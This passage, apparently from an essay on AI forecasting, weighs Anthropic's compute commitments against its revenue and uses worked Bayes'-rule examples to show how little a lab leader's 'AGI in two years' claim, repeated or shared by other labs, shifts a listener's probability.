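Anthropic's compute contracts are strong evidence that the company believes in its product, but much weaker evidence about its date for powerful AI. The $448 billion due by the end of 2030 comes to about $105 billion a year. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, so the payments would be nearly 1.6 times current revenue. Anthropic clearly expects rapid growth, but its revenue has been growing several-fold a year, and another year or two of that growth would cover the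 payments without AGI.

The other labs face different rules. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Parekh reports that OpenAI's offering is now expected next year. The safe harbor can cover a listed company's ordinary forecasts, so Musk can now make predictions about Grok with more legal protection than Anthropic had in its prospectus.

### What one announcement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment a listener should make. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within two years, and then a lab leader announces "AGI in two years". If AGI really is that close, the leader would say so 90% of the time. If it isn't, the leader would still say so 70% of the time, because of optimism, fundraising or an honest mistake. The new probability is:

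(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.74 = 24%

The announcement raises the probability by only 4 points. The result depends mostly on how often the leader would make the same claim when it is false:

| Chance of the claim if AGI is not near | Probability of AGI after the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |

These percentages are only illustrative, but a leader's record gives some idea of which row of the table applies. Musk has made this kind of claim at least three times since March 2024, so the first row is probably close for him, and another such prediction should barely change a reader's estimate. Hassabis has not given a date that early, so the same prediction from him would be much stronger evidence.

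Agreement among labs adds less evidence than it seems to. If three leaders made the claim independently, each with the example's probabilities of 90% and 70%, the probability would rise to 35%. But they read the same research, hire from the same group of people and compete for the same investors. If they would all make the claim in the same circumstances, three announcements provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 24%. A leader who repeats an announcement also adds no evidence, unless they have learned something new since the last one.

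A leader who normally predicts AGI within two years but declines to do so provides much stronger evidence. In the same example, that would happen 10% of the time if AGI were near and 30% of the time if it weren't:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.02 / 0.26 = 8%

The listener's probability falls by 12 points, three times as much as it rose after the announcement. A postponement by a lab that profits from early dates therefore deserves more attention than the original date did.
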